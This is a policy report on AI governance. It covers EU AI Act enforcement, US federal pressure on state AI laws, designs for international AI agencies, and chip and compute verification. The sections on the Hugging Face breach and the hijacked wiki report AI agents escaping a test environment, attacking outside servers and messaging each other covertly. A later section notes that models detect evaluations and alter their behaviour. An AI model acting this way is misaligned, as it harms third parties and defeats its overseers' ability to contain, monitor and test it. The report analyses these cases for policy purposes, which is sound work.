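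The next government to consider building a bomb may look closely at what happened to the states that tried. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, while it was still a member of the treaty. During the attacks, Grossi warned the Board that the conflict could bring down the whole non-proliferation regime. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep its own weapons, and nobody has attacked it since its first nuclear test.

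## Who controls AI rules inside a union: the EU and the United States

An AI company is easier to control than a government with a nuclear weapons programme, because the company is already subject to a government's laws. Inside a union, the difficulty is deciding whose laws should apply. The EU has given the European Commission authority over the most capable AI models. The United States has no comparable federal law, and since December 2025 its president has been trying to get the states to give up their own AI laws.

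### Why the Commission supervises the models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. National authorities enforce much of it, including most of the rules on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive powers to supervise the providers of general-purpose models. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

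The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise". Few people know how to test a frontier model, and 27 national authorities would compete to hire them to test the same product.

The EU's experience with data protection suggests another reason. Under EU data protection law, a company's main regulator is the one in the country where it has its EU headquarters. Ireland therefore supervises many of the large American technology companies on behalf of the whole Union, and other countries' regulators have complained that it is slow and lenient. If one national regulator similarly supervised an AI model sold in all 27 countries, weak enforcement there would affect the whole Union.

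National authorities can still ask the Commission to act, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. A scientific panel of 60 experts can also vote, by majority, to send the AI Office a formal alert. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to an overview of the law by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

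The EU's central institutions have since gained more authority. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) described as further centralisation. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now also enforces some of the rules for AI systems that providers build on their own models, such as a developer's chatbot. National security remains with the member states, and the Act does not cover purely military AI.

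The EU still has little central expertise in AI safety. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on it. The IAEA has more than seven times as many inspectors as the office has safety staff, and the material they look for does not change from one year to the next.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk that a model causes large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform.

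A chip that carries out 4 × 10^14 of these operations per second in practice would need about 800 years to reach the threshold, but 10,000 such chips would need 29 days. Training on this scale is too expensive for most companies and universities, but the leading AI developers can easily afford it.

Like the 8 kg of plutonium in nuclear safeguards, the threshold is a measurable substitute for something hard to measure. A developer can calculate the figure before training finishes, but can test what a model can do only once the model exists. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

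Compute is only a rough measure of a model's danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities do not create such a risk.

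### Duties, the code of practice and fines

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

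A voluntary code of practice turns these general duties into specific ones. For example, it gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the law, but the Commission has promised signatories more trust and says it will focus on checking that they follow the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show in another way that it complies with the law.

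The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and other information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Before then, it depended on providers' goodwill. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

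The power to take a model off the market is weaker than many summaries suggest. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), concludes that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. But the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry out a requested measure.

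The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A company can be fined for refusing to answer questions or give access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Euratom could take uranium away from a careless company, whereas the AI Office can only make it expensive to keep offering a model.

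### The agents that got out

The first test of these powers concerns events that began before the Commission could use them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a supposedly closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed models reaching the internet, and after a second warning on 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

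In September OpenAI confirmed a third case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI later filed an incident report. The law requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when OpenAI filed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers discovered the takeover, as other outsiders did with China's illegal CFC-11. Self-reporting is of little use when the company has not noticed the incident.

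The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of July, Reuters reported in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests that followed covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

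The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December 2026, it had opened no formal investigation and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Four months is not long for a case of this kind, and the EU took far longer to use its rule-of-law regulation against Hungary. But AI developers can release several new models in four months, whereas Hungary's courts changed slowly.

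### Does the law cover a model that nobody has released?

The Commission's case may depend on an exemption for research. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. If the exemption covers that model, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess the model's risks or report what it did.

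There are several ways around this conclusion, but the one in the same article, which says that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", seems weak. Hugging Face's servers are outside the laboratory, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and it is hard to describe an unplanned escape that way.

The Commission has suggested that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. Pistillo (2025) examines this idea in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A company that uses a model usually builds it into a larger system with access to tools and data. If the company puts that system into service, even as its own system, a recital of the Act treats the model as if it were on the market. Pistillo thinks the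 exemption for scientific research is narrow because it covers only models developed and used solely for that purpose.

This argument is persuasive for a model that writes a company's software every day, but less so for one that the company was only testing, since Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act. Putting a system into service for one's own use also means use "in the Union", and a company could say that it had run the model only in the United States.

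A third route is to apply the rules for models that reach the market. Their providers must assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. If any model involved in the incidents was later released in Europe, the Commission could ask whether its provider had done this properly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans similarly think the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

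Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions did not provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to be as broad as the companies might hope. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the current text cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its test environment.

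The difficulty comes from treating AI as a product, which the law regulates from the point of sale. That makes sense for a defective toy, which harms nobody until a shop sells it, but an AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Pistillo notes that the models companies keep for themselves are often their most capable. IAEA inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they missed nuclear work that the government had not declared.

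### How far EU rules reach abroad

A provider that places a model on the EU market must follow the AI Act wherever it is based, and a provider outside the Union must usually appoint a representative inside it. The prospect of selling to some 450 million people gives a company in California a reason to comply with a law it never agreed to, much as trade bans gave countries a reason to join the ozone treaty.

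Companies sometimes apply EU standards worldwide because it is cheaper to make a single version of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for rules on how developers make their models. A developer that trains one model for the whole world has to secure and test it only once, and Americans benefit as much as Europeans. The effect is weaker for features that are easy to vary by country, such as labels on AI-generated images.

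A company can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. Scannell adds that a restriction in Europe might matter little if the model remained available on the internet. The EU's leverage comes from sales, so it is weakest against a laboratory that uses its best model only internally.

Other governments can retaliate too. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital markets, according to The Next Web. The Commission has to weigh that threat when it considers a large fine on an American AI company, much as EU governments weighed Hungary's veto when they decided on its funds. Uuk summarises New York Times reporting that the commissioners had still not decided in September whether to strengthen AI regulation, because of the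 possible economic and geopolitical harm.

### How Washington buys state laws

In the United States, the Constitution lets Congress override state laws in fields where it has power to legislate. Congress cannot order a state to pass a law, but it can offer the state money on condition that it does. The Supreme Court set out the limits on such offers in two cases.

In the first, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress had voted to withhold 5% of certain highway grants from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. The Court ruled against the state 7–2. It held that a condition on federal money is lawful if the spending serves the general welfare and the condition is clear to the state, relates to the purpose of the money, and does not require the state to do anything unconstitutional.

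The Court upheld the condition because the highway money was meant to make travel safe. Young people were driving across state borders to drink where the age limit was lower, and this was causing accidents in the neighbouring states. The Court added that financial pressure must not become compulsion, but it considered the threat of losing 5% of the highway money only mild encouragement. By 1988 every state had raised its drinking age to 21.

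The second case, *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), concerned Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states finance together. President Barack Obama's health reform required states to extend Medicaid to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the funding for existing patients. Seven justices found this coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". The Court ruled that Congress could offer money for the expansion but could not withdraw existing funding from states that refused. Expansion became optional, and ten states had still not accepted it in 2025, although the federal government pays 90% of the cost.

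The EU has no equivalent of the *Sebelius* limit. Its measures against Hungary had to be proportionate, but no fixed principle protects money a member already expects to receive.

### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considers most burdensome. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national standard, which would leave states free to protect children and to decide how their own agencies use AI.

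The money came from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband internet. After the administration told states to choose cheaper technology, about $21 billion was no longer needed to build networks, though states still hoped to spend it on related projects. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for that leftover money, as far as federal law allowed. It also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

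Conditional funding usually pushes a state to adopt a rule, as with the drinking age in the United States and the courts in Hungary. Here the central government offers money to states that have fewer AI rules.

| | Money at risk | Share of a state's budget | Who set the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking age (*Dole*) | 5% of certain highway grants | Less than 0.5% in South Dakota | Congress |
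| Medicaid (*Sebelius*) | All federal Medicaid money | More than 10% in the average state | Congress |
| AI laws (2025 order) | Leftover broadband money; California's whole grant was $1.86 billion | At most 0.6% of one year's budget in California | The president |

The amount is too small to count as coercion. Losing its entire broadband grant would barely affect California's budget of about $320 billion. The condition is therefore easier to defend under *Sebelius* but less likely to influence California, the state whose laws matter most to AI companies.

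The last column shows a bigger legal problem. The power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress, and the 2021 law contains no requirement about AI regulation. States also applied for their grants years before anyone mentioned such a condition, so they could not have clearly understood what they were agreeing to. The administration can reply that AI services need broadband and that burdensome laws would waste the investment. This connection is looser than the one between drinking and road safety, since a law about dangerous AI models does not affect how quickly a village gets fibre broadband.

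Courts have already ruled on similar funding conditions. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Transportation Department from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transport grants. The judge found that Congress had not authorised the requirement.

### What states, Congress and courts did next

The order did not stop the largest states. New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI later the same month. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It also requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models. The EU's AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, so a state legislature has addressed a danger that the EU's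 central regulator may lack the power to address.

Smaller states have been more cautious. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Republican-controlled Utah that it opposed a bill requiring safety plans for frontier models, and the bill failed. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May. The state's governor had disliked the original law from the start, and legislators had already postponed it, so the change was probably not due to the administration alone.

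The administration's other main argument in court is that state AI laws unlawfully burden trade between states. This argument is hard to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law that requires farmers in other states to meet its pig housing standards if they want to sell pork in California. California used access to its market to influence producers elsewhere, much as the EU does.

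Congress had rejected a similar idea before the order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have tied broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law overriding state rules on AI development, but Congress had not passed such a law by the spring.

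State officials can also use older laws. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena. A federal law aimed only at AI rules might leave these general powers in place, although companies would argue otherwise.

### One national rule or fifty experiments

Supporters of a single national rule point to the cost of complying with many state rules. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 measures on AI. A large developer can afford lawyers in every state, but a start-up may not, so differing state rules could protect the large companies they were meant to restrain. Supporters also object that California in effect regulates for people in Texas, who have no vote there. The federal government also has experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and access to secret intelligence, that no state can match.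 The EU gave a similar reason for putting the Commission in charge.

The case for leaving AI rules to the states goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and a bad state law is easier to correct than a bad national one. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked.

Brandeis's argument fits catastrophic risks badly, because a state that experiments with lax rules puts the rest of the country at risk. So far, however, the strictest large states have tended to set the standard for AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and developers want to sell in California and New York. This protection would weaken if developers moved their headquarters and research elsewhere, though they would probably still want Californian customers.

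Much therefore depends on what a national rule would contain. A federal minimum would remove the danger of a lenient state and still let California go further, as it has long done on car exhaust with federal permission. A federal maximum would give companies the uniformity they want, but a low one would reduce protection for everybody. For general-purpose models, the EU largely chose a common standard that member states may not exceed, but it first wrote detailed duties into that standard, and national governments voted on them. The December 2025 order would remove state rules before any federal ones exist. It also uses a condition that the Senate, where every state has two votes, had rejected almost unanimously five months earlier.

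## Designs for an international AI agency

No law yet covers every developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so researchers have been designing international bodies that might. The idea became prominent in May 2023, when three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful systems would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect them and require audits. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the following month. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), nobody had worked out a substantive proposal at that point, and critics attacked the comparison with nuclear energy. Several detailed designs now exist.

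### Four possible institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did.
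- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together in one large laboratory, like the physics centre CERN.

Only the Governance Organization might have binding powers, but the other bodies could support it. For instance, countries could gain access to the Collaborative's technology by accepting the rules. However, an AI system valuable enough to attract governments could also be dangerous in their hands.

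The other two designs also have problems. The IPCC's assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI, which leaves governments more room to push their own views. The Safety Project would need companies to give outsiders access to their most valuable models, and it might draw safety researchers away from where those models are built.

Ho and colleagues left open how strictly the Governance Organization should check compliance. It could rely on countries' own reports, audit their regulators or inspect large data centres, but governments would find each step harder to accept than the last. Later designs differ in how strict these checks would be and in how they would put pressure on states.

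### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so no foreign inspector would need to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly.

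The model comes from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The United States can enforce the standards by barring the airlines of countries that fall short of them. In the same way, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

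In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade limits into its own law before being certified. The penalty would then apply unless governments acted to prevent it, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. Trager and colleagues admit that if a large market left, other countries might drop their restrictions too.

For example, they suggest a country might have to require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These limits fit together well, because 1,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10^24 operations if each performed 4 × 10^14 per second, as in the earlier example.

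The organization could start with a few willing countries and would not need a treaty. Its board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. But it would cover only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its armed forces. The import limits would also be hard to apply because customs officers, who can stop a shipment of chips, cannot easily tell which AI model helped to design a car.

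### Advanced chips for compliant states

Belfield's International AI Agency would take three tasks from the IAEA: setting standards, monitoring compliance and sharing the benefits of the technology. It would monitor companies and data centres themselves. National AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, which governments would turn into common standards. The agency would then compare companies' conduct with their published commitments and try out remote monitoring, and finally visit data centres.

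A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty place restrictions on nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. The United States has limited sales of such chips to China since October 2022. Belfield's agreement would add a way for a country to regain access.

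A register of AI chips is feasible because many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six firms, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start it. The agreement would not affect ordinary computers, since the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

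This is the kind of conditionality the EU uses, with chips in place of money, except that a seller has no control over chips it has already delivered. Belfield expects chips to go out of date so quickly that countries will have to keep buying. Future chips might also slow down or stop unless the supplier regularly renewed a digital licence. A sale would then resemble the lease of reactor fuel that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants proposed in 1946. Buyers would have to trust the supplier not to withhold the licence over a trade dispute.

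### Who would be under pressure?

Suppose a year's use of the best chips is worth 100 to a state, and the state loses 20 through delays, inspections and reduced secrecy if it accepts the agency's rules. The table compares three states.

| State | Value of chips if it complies | Value if it refuses | Loss from refusing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imports all its chips | 100 | 0 | 100 | Complies |
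| Makes inferior chips | 100 | 60 | 40 | Complies, unless the rules cost more than 40 |
| Controls the supply | 100 | 100 | 0 | Complies only if it wants the rules anyway |

The importing state resembles the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Conditions of this kind therefore already work on importers. The conditions would also have to cover cloud services, or a state that could not buy chips would rent them abroad.

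China is the obvious example of a state that makes inferior chips. The pressure on such a state weakens as its own chips improve. If they become worth 85, it loses only 15 by refusing and no longer complies. Withholding foreign chips also gives it a stronger reason to improve its own. China might refuse from the start, because it could easily lose more than 40 from inspections by an agency of American allies. Belfield thought the agency would probably have to begin without China.

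*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. Yet in January 2025, under severe American export restrictions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and claimed that it rivalled the leading systems. Chip limits can slow a country in China's position, but they probably cannot make it accept inspectors.

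Nobody can easily withhold chips from the United States. Taiwan could in principle, since it manufactures them, and so could the Netherlands, which supplies essential machines. Both depend on American military protection, so neither is likely to try.

The United States can also relax the conditions for others. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue, a condition unrelated to AI safety. Belfield had expected the export controls to last because both American parties supported them.

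The import limits that Trager and his colleagues propose would fill part of this gap, because American companies sell AI worldwide. If the United States would lose 30 units by giving up foreign customers and 20 by accepting the rules, it would do better to accept them. An agency that could use both chip limits and import limits would reach more states, because chip limits put pressure on countries that buy the hardware and import limits on countries that sell the finished AI. But its members would have to be willing to close their markets to American companies and risk American tariffs in return.

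### A register of AI services

Bayer (2026), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, describes a smaller body that the EU would launch. States, companies, researchers and civil society would all be members. Its only purpose would be to prevent catastrophes, and it would leave out privacy and bias because governments disagree too much about them. (Christoph (2024), in *Proposal for the Establishment of an International Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, gave almost the same name to a more conventional body, founded by treaty under the United Nations.)

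The organisation would control application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to an AI model. It would keep a register of licensed APIs for high-risk models, possibly under a new internet domain, .aiapi. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their access keys. A rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours.

States could veto the founding standards, and so block a new rule, but they could not veto technical enforcement to protect a company that had broken an existing one. Baruch wanted a similar limit on the veto in 1946, though for use against governments rather than companies.

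Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs, copy registered ones or run models in closed systems. These gaps are serious because the scheme would not cover models that companies use only internally, such as the one OpenAI considers mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also run it without the developer's API. The proposal relies on contracts and reputation to avoid coercion by states, but a reckless company would have little reason to register. The EU could require registration as a condition of selling in its market, which would strengthen the scheme but reintroduce the coercion it is meant to avoid.

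### A treaty to halt training

The designs described above would let AI development continue under supervision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would stop most of it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would stay in force until researchers knew how to build such AI safely, which could take decades.

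The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, the same threshold at which the certification scheme would require a licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have banned training it. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed used above, 16 chips would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years.

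An Executive Council would run the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. This would address the problem of China by giving it joint control. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, and members could take further action to disrupt a dangerous project. But neither of the two council members could outvote the other, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the threat of resumed training.

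A government that left the treaty could quickly resume AI development, because the treaty lets data centres keep their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure from nothing might take a decade or more, which would give other states much longer to respond. They still chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI. Baruch's plan carried a similar risk, because a country could have seized a working nuclear plant.

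They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

| Design | Members | Rules | Inspection | Punishment | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues: Governance Organization | States, possibly with companies and civil society | Standards that states choose to adopt | From self-reporting to data-centre visits | Possible import limits | Possible loss of access to shared AI |
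| Trager and colleagues | Willing states first, then others | Minimum standards, put into national law | Audits of governments | Loss of certification and trade | Same as losing certification |
| Belfield | Probably US allies without China | National rules brought into line | Remote monitoring, later visits | No new advanced chips | No new advanced chips |
| Bayer | States, companies, researchers, civil society | States can veto founding standards | Compliance checks on registered APIs | Loss of access keys | Loss of recognition |
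| Scher and colleagues | Led by the US and China; open to all | The Executive Council can change them | Chips, data centres and researchers | Sanctions, then disruption | Treatment as an outsider |

None of these designs would let other members impose a rule on the United States against its will. At most, they would give an agency supranational authority over weaker states.

### What inspectors would check

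An agency could check four things, each with a rough counterpart in nuclear inspection.

| Object | Nuclear counterpart | Method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Uranium and plutonium | Registers, serial numbers, random audits | Many chips have already been sold |
| Data centres | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Power use, heat images, visits | Other computing looks similar |
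| Training runs | The enrichment process | Usage records, meters on chips | Records can be falsified; secure meters do not exist yet |
| Finished models | The enriched product | Tests of dangerous abilities | Models can recognise tests, and copies leave no gap |

Chips are the easiest to count. Suppose a register lists a million of them, and auditors check a random sample. If 10,000 are missing, enough for a large training run, the auditors need to check only about 230 to have a 90% chance of noticing. If only 16 are missing, they would have to check about 134,000 to have the same chance. Auditors could therefore detect a secret frontier project fairly easily, but would find it very hard to enforce a ban on small clusters.

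Auditors could do some of this remotely. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a coded message within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 km away. But a register would not include chips that changed hands before it began. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies search for those, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

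Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. It is harder to establish what they are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as other work, such as climate modelling.

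A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would be better. One design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, using only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. However, no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and four more years to get enough of them into use. If they had started in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries might be making advanced chips, in which case a handful of suppliers could no longer insist on the meters.

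Ansari found the same mismatch across the field, where the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. For now, the EU and other governments rely on figures that companies report. Ansari also argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. IAEA seals work on this principle.

### Which nuclear tools carry over?

In a 2026 review, Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She considered how difficult each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would want it and how soon it could start. Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material and have no direct AI equivalent.

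A database of public information came out best. Like the IAEA's database, it would collect news, research papers and patents. It would also include shipping data on chips, and label everything by country, company and model. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

Voluntary reporting got a medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA about uranium trade that they are not obliged to declare, and AI companies already publish reports on new models. The companies could also report incidents and the results of attempts to break their safeguards, but they would decide what to leave out.

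Full inventories of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants submit, got a low rating, mainly because no central body exists that could demand the inventories and keep them confidential. Creating an agency would remove this obstacle, so the low rating is not an argument against one.

The ratings show what could start soon, not what would detect a violation. A public database might reveal a new data centre but would probably miss a secret training run inside a known one. The inventory would be a better basis for inspections. Krawec recommends combining public information, companies' reports and independent checks, as the IAEA does, so that a false statement in one source is likely to conflict with another.

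### Where AI differs from uranium

Stolen uranium shows up as a shortfall in its owner's records, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. No inspector could track every copy of every public model. Gomes reports that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free programs let people run smaller ones at home. He also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

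Belfield replies that training a frontier model is a physical process. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. He is right about training, but his argument does not apply once a model has been released or stolen. An agency would have to act before a dangerous model existed, or at least before it left a secure building. Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips that run the models, though older chips would still lack them.

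Measuring what a model can do is a separate problem. Inspecting uranium does not change its weight or enrichment, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal data and training records does not solve this. An agency could still use tests to identify dangerous models, because a model that helps design a pathogen in a test has shown that it can. But a harmless result is weak evidence of safety, so the agency could not rely on tests to declare a model safe.

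For this reason most designs, like the EU's AI Act, fall back on compute, the computing power used in training. Limits on compute quickly weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. To remain as strict, their limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. DeepSeek's R1 used less than half the compute at which EU law presumes a systemic risk.

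*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the compute limit whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. That keeps the limit relevant but extends it to more and more computers, eventually including those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. The IAEA has never faced a problem like this, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink over time, while the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls by two-thirds every year. A compute limit is better seen as a way to gain several years than as a permanent barrier.

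Another common objection, recorded in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. This difference matters less than it seems, because companies are subject to national law and, on Belfield's estimate, only five to ten of them would need close supervision. Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons for fear of losing theirs.

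Private traders can also evade controls that their own governments support. According to Gomes, by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in about eight months. At the H100 price given above, that is about 5,000 chips. Assembled in one place, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about two months.

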